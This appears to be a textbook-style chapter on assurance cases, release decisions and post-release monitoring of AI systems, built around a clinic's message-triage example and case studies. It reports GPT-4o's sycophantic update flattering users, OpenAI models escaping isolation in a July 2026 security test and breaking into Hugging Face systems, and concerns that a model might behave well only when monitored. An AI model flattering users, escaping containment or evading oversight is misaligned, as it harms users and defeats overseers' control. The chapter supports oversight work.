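| The system misses fewer than 1% of urgent messages | No misses in 299; the upper bound is just under 1% | Later messages resemble these | Only about 30 concerned breathing, which matters more in a flu season |
| Nurses can keep up with the marks | About 69 marks a day, and nurses have time for 80 | About 1,000 English messages a day | None found |
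| Nurses act on the marks | In the pilot, nurses dismissed none of 200 correctly marked urgent messages | They behave the same once colleagues stop checking | Months of false alarms may make them careless |
| No known serious failure reaches a patient | Ordinary software sends the informal stroke descriptions straight to a nurse | The testers looked in the right places | Patients may use other phrases |
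| The system stays as tested | The clinic reruns its secret messages on every new version | The supplier announces every change | The language model's developer may change it without notice |

The subclaims must together establish the main claim. With no dismissals in 200 messages, the upper bound on the rate of wrong dismissals is about 1.5%. If the system misses fewer than 1% of urgent messages and nurses dismiss fewer than 1.5% of those it marks, together they miss fewer than 2.5%, even if nurses never catch an unmarked one. This is lower than the 3% missed today. But each bound comes from a method that can be wrong 5% of the time, so the clinic can have only 90% confidence in the total.

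### Leveson's criticism and the Nimrod aircraft

The clinic's staff have spent months on this project, and they could easily collect only the evidence that supports approval. The engineer Nancy Leveson is probably the best-known critic of safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety. In *NYTimes*, a thread on a mailing list for system safety engineers, Leveson (2014) argued that people who must follow a specific process can't choose which information to show a regulator, and so aren't subject to confirmation bias. Another message in the thread, *NYTimes*, adds that reviewers have the same bias as the people who write the cases, and recommends detailed rules based on past experience instead.

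The standard example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of a government inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the inquiry's finding that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which gave them little reason to look for what could bring it down.

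According to *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a summary by the consultancy Risktec, the Haddon-Cave inquiry wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and have them written in-house. It also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", as a reminder that their purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety.

Other specialists take confirmation bias seriously without rejecting safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also find the concern credible, though they reject some other objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development.

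A more contested objection concerns accident rates. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, wrote that some industries using safety cases "have experienced much higher accident rates", and named offshore oil as an example. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, called this a bold statement. Drilling at sea is dangerous under any form of regulation, so comparing it with other industries can't show the effect of safety cases. A fair comparison would need the same industry with and without them.

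Leveson's alternative works best where experience has shown which steps prevent accidents. There is much less of that experience with AI, and a prescribed process can omit a hazard just as a safety case can. Engineers in the same mailing-list thread, *NYTimes*, suggested that safety cases increase the need for strong adversarial review. In practice, an independent reviewer would try to prove the main claim wrong.

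At the clinic, such a reviewer might start with the row where nobody found a reason for doubt. The clinic expects twice as many messages after holidays, according to its charter. On those days the system would produce about 138 marks in English, but the nurses have time for only 80. The tests covered whether the software could cope with a busy day, but nobody thought to check whether the nurses could. The clinic can fix the problem by adding a nurse whenever more than about 1,150 English messages arrive in a day.

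A reviewer's independence isn't enough, since the Nimrod case had an independent adviser. The clinic can test its reviewer by planting a few errors in the case, such as a wrong sample size. If the reviewer finds only one out of five, the lack of further objections is weak evidence that the case is sound.

### Five decision rules

Even a sound assurance case doesn't determine what the clinic should do. Here is how five common decision rules apply to the clinic's results.

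| Decision rule | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pass mark: the upper bound on misses must be below 1% | Approve | Don't approve, because the bound is 6.4% |
| Blocking findings: no serious known failure may reach patients | Approve, since the stroke descriptions now go to a nurse | Approve, if the same safeguard covers these languages |
| Comparison with current practice: the system must do better than nurses | Approve; a system that missed 3% would have a 1 in 9,000 chance of this result | Undecided; the chance would be 1 in 4 |
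| Expected loss: choose the option with the least harm on average | Approve | Approve |
| Expert judgement: doctors who have read the outputs must be satisfied | Depends on the doctors | Depends on the doctors |

The fixed pass mark is easy to check and hard to relax afterwards. But it doesn't account for what happens to patients while the clinic waits for more evidence. It also passes a system with a bound of 0.9% but fails one with a bound of 1.1%, just as it would fail one with a bound of 20%.

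Treating a serious failure as a blocking finding prevents a good average from outweighing it. But this rule works only if the testers find the failure, which depends on their luck and skill.

Comparing a system with current practice takes into account what would happen without it, which is useful where current practice is poor. But the comparison also makes an unimpressive system look good if a clinic's nurses are doing badly for a reason the clinic could fix more cheaply, such as understaffing on Mondays.

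R-BED calculates expected loss by multiplying the probability of a failure by the probability that it leads to harm and by the average severity of that harm. If a missed message is equally dangerous whether a nurse or the system missed it, the clinic only needs to compare miss rates. For other languages, the clinic's earlier Bayesian calculation gave a 97% probability of a 0.5% miss rate and a 3% probability of a 5% rate. The expected rate is about 0.6%, compared with 3% for nurses. If nurses acted on every mark, the system would prevent about 26 missed messages a year in those languages but raise about 2,700 false alarms. Nurses would look like the better choice only if the clinic had started out about 91% sure, or more, of the 5% rate.

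This is a serious argument against the pass mark, but "other languages" groups several languages together, and only 15 of the 45 messages were in Polish. The calculation includes only two miss rates, so it leaves out the possibility that the system does well in most of these languages but misses a fifth of urgent messages in one of them. The result also depends on the clinic's starting figures. R-BED adds that a small expected loss never makes a prohibited or irreversible harm acceptable. It also calls for a stress scenario, a severe but plausible case that the organisation must be able to withstand, such as the system failing for a whole weekend without anyone noticing.

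Experts can consider evidence that no test has measured. But their judgement is hard for others to check, and experts who want the project to succeed may judge generously. The clinic can reduce this risk by letting experts delay a release but not waive a failed criterion. R-BED allows exceptions to its rules only with a written reason, a named approver and an expiry date, and an exception does not change the status of the evidence.

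### The clinic's decision

The clinic can approve the system for everything in its charter, restrict it to part of that use, introduce it in stages, delay it or refuse it. Refusal is right if the system has a serious failure that nobody can fix or contain, or if its benefits are too small to justify the risk. Delay makes sense when a particular test or repair could change the decision, but its drawback is that nurses overlook about 18 urgent English messages each month the clinic waits. Introducing the system in stages makes sense when some problems will appear only in real use and the clinic can reverse them.

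The clinic approves the system for messages in English, with the extra nurse on busy days. Nurses keep reading every message in other languages, because the 6.4% bound does not meet the criterion the clinic set in advance for each language group. Under R-BED, this is a restriction, which must include a safeguard outside the model that keeps the unresolved risk away from patients. The clinic uses ordinary software to identify the language and send anything that isn't clearly English to a nurse. Using the system for a random 5% of patients writing in Polish would expose fewer patients to the risk but would not protect that 5%.

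R-BED warns that a system can meet every claim made about it and still hurt people, and the restriction could cause such harm. If nurses read marked English messages first and everything else later, an urgent message in Polish could wait longer than it does today. A nurse should therefore read the 150 messages in other languages as they arrive, before anyone turns to the unmarked English ones.

Meanwhile, the system can run silently on those 150 messages, with a doctor checking any that it marks as urgent but the nurse does not. Patients then get much of the benefit estimated in the expected-loss calculation, and the doctor reads about seven false alarms a day. After another 85 days, the clinic will have about 300 urgent messages in other languages, enough to meet the criterion if the system misses none. The clinic should still look at each language separately before extending the approval.

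The English approval expires on 31 October, before the flu season, unless the clinic has tested the system on enough of last winter's messages about breathing by then. Three nurses use the system for the first two weeks, and the others join if those weeks meet standards the clinic wrote down beforehand.

The medical director signs the approval because they are accountable for patients' safety. R-BED requires each approval to name the person who gave it. If a failure could cause severe or irreversible harm, the approver must not be the head of testing or the project owner. The person the clinic authorised to block a release can veto it over any failure on the agreed list. The director decides on other objections and records any they overrule, with the reasons.

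*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) calls for people outside the team that builds and runs a system to assess it, because insiders may have conflicts of interest, though outsiders may lack access to important data. The method includes a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life. Kim and colleagues tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing, and interviewed six experts. The trials found problems specific to each system but didn't test whether the method leads to better decisions. In the clinic's case, a consultant paid by the supplier would work outside the team but still have a conflict of interest.

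### GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, the model many people used in ChatGPT. The measurements were favourable, but the company's own testers had doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update was tested.

| Kind of test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, on stored data | Generally good |
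| Spot checks | Experienced staff talked to the model at length, in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks" | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| A/B tests | A small number of users tried the update; OpenAI counted thumbs up and down, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

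None of the testers explicitly reported that the model was sycophantic, or too agreeable. Some were more worried about its changed tone and style. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these impressions alone, but decided to launch it because the users who tried it had responded well.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI considered this a possible safety concern, including for users' mental health. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

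OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company's written description of how its models should behave already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests it used for launch decisions tracked it. In an assurance case, this would have been a subclaim with no evidence. The good scores in maths and coding were not evidence for it, because a sycophantic model could score equally well. The A/B test may even have been misleading. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so a sycophantic model would probably do well, especially after training on the same kind of feedback.

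In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the launch. He argues that AI researchers are used to improving measurable scores and can easily forget how much they haven't measured. He also credits OpenAI with handling the response well and publishing an unusually useful account of how it makes such decisions.

OpenAI then promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability, invented facts and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block the launch. It committed to blocking launches because of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and planned to let volunteers try some updates first.

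These commitments give testers' doubts a formal role, but they don't specify how strong a doubt must be to stop a launch, so somebody still has to judge that each time.

### When results and doubts conflict

In hindsight, OpenAI's testers were right. But testers may also feel uneasy about good updates, and a company that held back every update that made them uneasy would release very little. Suppose, with invented figures, that one update in ten is harmful, and that testers feel uneasy about 90% of harmful updates and half of good ones. When they feel uneasy, the probability that the update is harmful rises from 10% to about 17%, or odds of 1 to 5. Delaying is then better if releasing a harmful update is more than five times as bad as delaying a good one. An update for hundreds of millions of people could easily meet that condition, especially if a few days of targeted testing would show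 whether it is harmful.

Test results and doubts about a system often concern different things. Suppose two of the clinic's nurses say that the system seems to overlook worried parents, although it missed none of the 299 urgent messages in English. If only 20 of those messages came from parents, the upper bound on the miss rate for that group is about 14%, so the test results don't contradict the nurses. The clinic can pull 100 urgent messages sent by parents from its stored records and run them through the system. The bound would fall to 3% if the system missed none of them, while a few misses would show that the nurses had noticed a real problem.

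Until the clinic has done this, it can send parents' messages straight to a nurse. Averaging the nurses' doubts with the test results would be a mistake, because 279 good results on everyone else's messages are weak evidence about parents' messages. If the new test finds misses, they still matter despite the good overall result.

### Release decisions at frontier developers

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company controls its most capable models from training to release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives a detailed summary in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model moves through three stages, and OpenAI relies on different protections at each.

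| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated computing environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | The model's own conduct, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | The model's own conduct, filters, and investigation of misuse afterwards |

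Before moving to the next stage, a model must go through a safety review that also covers its safeguards. OpenAI treats the step from research to internal use as a large change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Before that step, OpenAI tests for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of staff coding sessions to see how the new model behaves. Before a public release, it runs more tests and automated attacks on the model, and reviews the warnings that monitoring raised while staff were using it. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

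The reviews follow a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped their isolation during a security test and broke into systems at another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI can now stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a model in training got limited internet access.

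In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI does not yet have full safety cases for such runs and calls that goal an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Leveson's criticism applies here too, since a developer that writes its own case usually wants the training run to continue.

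Thresholds also link test results to release decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model at the "Critical" level also requires safeguards during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In response, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for the release rather than refusing to release the model.

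In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biology, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

As with searches for failures, not finding an ability is weaker evidence than finding one. A model may fail a test only because its testers gave it poor tools or instructions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists a commitment to test in ways that don't underestimate a model's abilities. Deciding whether testers have tried hard enough still takes judgement.

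These procedures therefore mix fixed rules with judgement, and outsiders can check some parts better than others.

| Step | Rule or judgement | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold | Judgement, based on tests | The published threshold and test results |
| Adding safeguards once it has | Rule | Whether the developer announces them |
| Deciding that the safeguards are sufficient | Judgement | How well they resist attacks after release |
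| Holding a safety review before the next stage | Rule | Little, unless OpenAI publishes the review |
| Passing or failing the model in that review | Judgement | The decision to release, but not necessarily the reasons |
| Stopping a research job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet | Rule, which software applies automatically | Incidents that OpenAI discloses |

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, final authority stays inside the company. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outsiders can't tell how often the leadership has rejected the group's recommendations unless OpenAI publishes that information.

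Outside testing gives the public some independent evidence. OpenAI regularly summarises third-party assessments in its system cards. It also supports assessors who want to publish more, after reviewing their work for confidentiality and accuracy. This review may protect legitimate secrets, but it also gives the company some influence over what readers learn about its model. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, each published their own report.

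Regulators may be able to ask for more. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks under California's law on frontier AI and systemic risks under the EU AI Act. It covers OpenAI's publicly released models and, in some cases, models used only by its staff that might get around human oversight. It may define catastrophic risk differently from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, so anyone checking a release decision has to know which framework OpenAI applied.

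## Monitoring after release

Once nurses start using the marks on real English messages, the clinic gets evidence that no earlier test could provide. Monitoring means collecting this evidence and acting on it. About 7,300 urgent English messages arrive in a full year of use, compared with 299 in the test. A failure that affects one urgent message in 2,000 had a 14% chance of appearing in the test, but in use it will happen three or four times a year. Monitoring also covers conditions that didn't exist during testing, such as patients who have learned which words get a quick answer, nurses who are tired of false alarms, and new versions of the system.

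These failures are useful evidence only if somebody notices them. Doctors labelled every message during the test, but nobody does so in service. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, cites research showing that labels giving the right answer are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after release. This causes most of the difficulty in designing a monitoring plan.

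### When inputs change and when performance changes

Software can track some signals without labels, such as how many messages arrive, how long they are, what they are about and how many the system marks. A shift in these figures is often called drift. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which asked how people measure AI medical devices in real use, uses "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" for much the same thing. The clinic should distinguish changes in its inputs from changes in performance, because either can happen without the other.

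| What happens | Do the messages look different? | Does the miss rate change? |
|---|---|---|
| Students join the clinic and write short, slangy messages that the system handles well | Yes | No |
| A flu season brings more messages about breathing | Yes | Yes, from 0.85% to 1.9% in the earlier example |
| The language model's developer replaces the model | No | Possibly |
| A new drug warning makes headaches urgent for patients who take the drug | No | Yes, if the system still treats them as routine |

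A change in the inputs is therefore a reason to check the system's performance, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Performance can also get worse while the figures stay stable. The system marks about 69 messages a day, and that number varies by around eight from day to day. If the miss rate rose from 0.5% to 3%, the system would mark only half a message fewer a day, which would be hard to notice. Participants in NIST's workshops warned of the "streetlight effect", in which people look where data is easy to get instead of where the problem is likely to be.

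Rerunning the clinic's secret test messages is a better way to catch the effects of an update. But those messages never change, so rerunning them can't show that patients have started to write differently. The clinic needs new labels on live messages to detect that.

### Finding the missed messages

Suppose the miss rate for English messages has risen to 3%, so the system misses about 0.6 urgent messages a day. The nurses, who read the unmarked messages later the same day, can log every urgent one they find. If they catch half, they will log one about every three days. But nurses who trust the marks may start to skim the unmarked messages. They would then log fewer misses, and the system would seem to have improved. A doctor who doesn't know what the nurses decided should therefore check some of the unmarked messages.

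The system leaves about 930 English messages a day unmarked. If the doctor reads a random 100 of them each day, they will find a missed urgent message about once every 16 days. Finding one proves little, since the doctor would still find one about every three months if the system missed only 0.5% of urgent messages.

The doctor can find more misses without reading more messages by concentrating on doubtful cases. Suppose the system gives each message an urgency score, and the 100 unmarked messages with the highest scores contain 70% of the misses. If the doctor reads 60 of those and 40 of the other 830, they will find a miss about every four days.

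Tracing later emergencies, as in outcomes analysis, can also find misses. If 30% of patients whose urgent messages were missed go to an emergency department within two days, this method finds about one miss every six days.

| Check | Average time between finds at a 3% miss rate | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Random 100 messages a day | 16 days | None from the selection, but finds are rare |
| 60 doubtful messages and 40 others | 4 days | Makes misses look four times as common as they are |
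| Tracing emergencies | 6 days, plus the wait for hospital records | Leaves out patients who don't go to hospital |
| The last two together | 3 days, apart from that wait | Both |

The clinic can correct the bias from favoring doubtful cases by weighting the results. The doctor reads 60 of the 100 doubtful messages, so each miss found there counts as 1.7 misses, while each miss found among the other messages counts as about 21. The corrected estimate is right on average, but it jumps whenever the doctor finds a miss among the other messages. The doctor will also take longer to find messages that the system confidently misjudged, about 115 days on average compared with 52 under the random audit, and would never find them by reading only doubtful cases.

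Tracing emergencies covers every message, however confident the system was. But it won't find patients who recover at home or go to a hospital that doesn't share its records. If patients without a car are less likely to go to hospital, the clinic will undercount misses among them. Some hospital visits also have nothing to do with the message, such as when somebody asks for a repeat prescription and then breaks a leg. A doctor has to read each message to decide whether it was related to the visit, and knowing that the patient ended up in hospital makes the message look more urgent than it did at the time. The clinic can reduce this hindsight bias by mixing in messages from patients who had no emergency and not telling the doctor which are which.

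Tracing can be much better than sampling at finding rare but serious failures. Suppose patients have another informal way of describing a stroke, which the testers didn't find and the system always misses. If eight such messages arrived in a year, a random audit of 100 messages a day would have a 40% chance of including none of them. Most people with a serious stroke reach a hospital, so tracing would probably reveal the problem.

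Small groups need their own checks. Parents send about one in 15 of the clinic's urgent messages. If the miss rate for parents rose to 10% while everyone else's stayed at 0.5%, the overall rate would be only about 1.1%, and the random audit would find a parent's missed message about every 70 days. If parents also write one in 15 of the unmarked messages, a doctor could read all of those, about 62 a day, and find a miss about once a week.

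### From an alert to a decision

The clinic has to decide in advance how many misses should trigger action. If the random audit triggers an alert at two misses within 30 days, a system with a miss rate of 0.5% will cause a false alert in about 4% of months, but the audit will catch a system with a rate of 3% only 58% of the time. If the audit concentrates on doubtful messages, the clinic can set the limit at four misses with about the same risk of a false alert and catch the worse system 95% of the time. This assumes that doubtful messages still contain 70% of the misses, which the clinic should check after every update.

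An alert is useless if nobody has to act on it. A participant in the NIST workshops said that the plan for responding to an anomaly was often unclear. At a conference in November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, head of the US patient-safety non-profit ECRI, asked of hospitals that use AI devices, "Who has the authority?" Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) divides this authority into the authority to override a device immediately, to suspend it across a unit, and to bring it back. The clinic could put its head triage nurse in charge of the monitoring plan and divide the decisions in the same way.

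| What the clinic observes | What it does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The topics or lengths of messages shift sharply | Audits more messages for two weeks | The owner |
| Several misses in one group, such as parents | Restricts the system by sending that group's messages straight to a nurse | The owner |
| More misses on the secret messages after an update | Returns to the previous version | The owner |
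| Four misses in the audit within 30 days | Suspends the marks | The medical director |
| A missed stroke, or a disclosure of another patient's records | Suspends the marks at once | Any nurse on duty |
| The supplier can't find or fix the cause | Withdraws the system | The medical director |

The clinic can return to the previous version only if the supplier keeps it available, so the contract should require this. While the system is suspended, nurses read messages in order of arrival, as they did before. The clinic should practise this occasionally, since nurses who have relied on the marks for a year may be slower without them. Only the medical director can restart the system, and only after it has passed the original test again.

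### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

A decline in a model's answers can be hard to notice, even for a company with millions of users, as Anthropic found in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the worse answers users had been getting to three faults in the infrastructure that ran its Claude models.

| Fault | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Software sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour |
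| A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the text | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| New code for choosing the next word exposed a hidden compiler bug | From 25 or 26 August; Anthropic withdrew the code on 4 and 12 September | The most probable word sometimes dropped out of consideration |

Before releasing changes, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers make spot checks, and tried the changes on a small group. None of this caught the decline that users reported. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still complete the task, and partly because the company relied too much on noisy evaluations. The first fault, which sent some requests to the wrong servers, would have been hard to see in any overall score. Suppose Anthropic had run 1,000 test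 tasks on its live servers in mid-August, with a usual success rate of 80%. About eight would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if all eight had failed, the score would have dropped by less than one percentage point, and chance alone typically moves such a score by 1.3 points.

Users noticed more, but their reports were confusing because the faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. A user whose request went to the wrong server was also likely to stay on it for follow-up requests, so some people had repeated problems while others had none. In early August, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change in how it distributed requests among servers sent more of them to the wrong ones. Complaints rose sharply that day, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the rise to the change.

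Privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the faulty answers. These limits protect people who tell Claude private things, and dropping them to speed up the repair would have been a serious loss. Diagnosis will be easier for the clinic because its doctors are already allowed to read patients' messages, though its supplier may not be allowed to. The clinic could remove names and other identifying details from a missed message before sending it to the supplier.

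In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem, and the workaround also happened to hide the compiler bug that caused the third fault. Engineers removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. This exposed the bug, which appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and even on whether debugging tools were running.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the systems that serve customers, and tools for investigating complaints while preserving privacy. It also added a test for unexpected characters. The continuous checks are a response to the routing fault, which a test on separate servers could not have revealed. However, Anthropic's evaluations also missed the Claude Code faults the following spring.

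Recording which server and version handled each request makes such faults easier to find, because engineers can compare complaints by server. The clinic should keep the same record for every message.

### What regulators ask for

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to monitor their systems after release, in proportion to the risk. According to *EU AI Act Article 72*, an online guide, they must systematically collect data on how a system performs in real use and update their risk assessment with it. The clinic has most of the data its supplier needs to meet this duty. The supplier can't count missed messages unless someone at the clinic labels them, so the two should agree beforehand on what the clinic will share. *Post-market monitoring*, another guide, notes an exemption for sensitive operational data from law enforcement, so providers may learn less about errors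 in police systems than in a clinic's.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, the duties to monitor performance and report serious incidents have applied since 2 August 2026 to high-risk AI covered by certain EU product-safety laws, two years before the main requirements for those products take effect. The Act originally called for a common template for monitoring plans by February 2026. Under the July amendment, the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

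The NIST report doesn't provide a ready-made method either. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, the infrastructure, how people interact with the system, security, compliance, and large-scale effects on people. Workshop participants, who included about 200 outside experts, said all six lack trusted standards. Rao and colleagues collected these views but didn't test any monitoring methods, so the report is better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of what works. For example, people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy, so the clinic shouldn't treat the share of complaints among the answers as a failure rate.

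FDA is moving towards measuring AI devices in hospitals. In its 2025 request for comment, it observed that static benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device behaves in a changing environment. In December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor AI-enabled devices in real use. FDA has authorised more than 1,600 of these devices (康, 2026, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*). Participating hospitals will supply 12 months of data, ECRI will test selected devices in its own laboratory, and a public website will show the results. This could reveal differences between hospitals that no single hospital could see. But the hospitals that volunteer may be the ones that use AI most carefully, in which case the results will look better than they would elsewhere.

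### Release as the real test

In August 2026, FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* asked whether stronger monitoring after release could replace some of the evidence FDA now wants before a product goes on sale. This would mean accepting "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks. The paper does not change policy. According to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, monitoring could include periodically repeating the original benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for drift. FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect changes that another company makes to the underlying model.

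Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues for this trade. A study before release examines one version with one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Monitoring tracks how the current version performs with its actual patients and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics helps companies get such devices approved, so it would benefit from a lighter process. Still, its argument about evidence is sound, though limited, and Waymo's record on public roads supports it.

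The clinic's figures also support it to some extent. Suppose the tests were badly wrong and the system missed 10% of urgent English messages, or two a day. The audit that focuses on doubtful cases would reach its limit of four misses in about five days. By then the system would have missed about six more messages than nurses do now, and nurses would have caught some of those later the same day. Each month the clinic delays, nurses overlook about 18 urgent English messages.

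The objection is that this exposes people to untested risks, often without their knowledge. A patient who writes to a clinic after an ordinary release may not have the protections of the Kenyan trial, such as written consent and an independent safety board. The promised evidence may also never arrive. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that only 34 of the devices it examined were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 12 of those had posted results. A company already selling a product has less reason to pay for a study that might end those sales.

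Monitoring also costs money and staff time. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, argues that the shift towards real-world oversight could benefit patients, but only if regulators enforce the monitoring and somebody funds it. Harvey also warns that a decline can go unnoticed for months. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association has told the FDA that monitoring should not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive" and pointed to disparities between hospitals. A village practice probably can't pay a doctor to read 100 messages a day, as a large hospital can.

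FDA may not let data from after release fill gaps in the evidence at all. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed this for some gaps, but that the agency has been reluctant to do it in practice. FDA had received more than 500 comments with competing advice when RAPS's *GenAI* reported on them.

The two sides disagree less about the clinic than about products in general. The harm from a bad release depends on how many extra failures it causes each day, how serious each one is, and how long it takes to detect and stop them. The clinic can keep all three low because its tests have already ruled out many bad systems, only three nurses use the marks at first, and a nurse still reads every message. The same argument would be much weaker for a product without those protections.

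### Harms that monitoring would catch too late

Release with monitoring is the wrong approach when a single failure would be unacceptable. The FDA's discussion paper, as Innolitics describes it, ranks AI functions by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. An AI that suggests a cream for poison ivy ranks low on both scales, while one that orders clot-dissolving drugs for a suspected stroke without asking anyone ranks high on both. Those drugs can cause fatal bleeding, and monitoring would reveal a mistaken order only after a patient had bled. Such a system needs strong evidence before release, for instance from a silent trial, and a doctor's approval for each order afterward.

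Relying on monitoring after release is also wrong when the release can't be undone. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because the model ran on the company's own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't take them back from everyone who has downloaded them. It also can see little of what they do with the model, a problem participants raised at the NIST workshops. The developer of an open model therefore has to look for possible problems before publishing it.

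Some harms are hard to observe even when each is moderate and the system is easy to switch off. Rao and colleagues cite concerns that harm could be spread so thinly over thousands of people that nobody can detect it in an individual, and that a model might behave well when it detects monitoring but pursue other goals when it doesn't. In other cases, the evidence never exists. If an AI system wrongly rejects good job applicants, the employer never sees how well they would have worked, and its records show only that most of the people it hired are doing fine. The employer could have people review a random sample of rejected applications and interview the promising candidates, but it has to arrange this before it starts using the system, because it can't reconstruct those interviews later.
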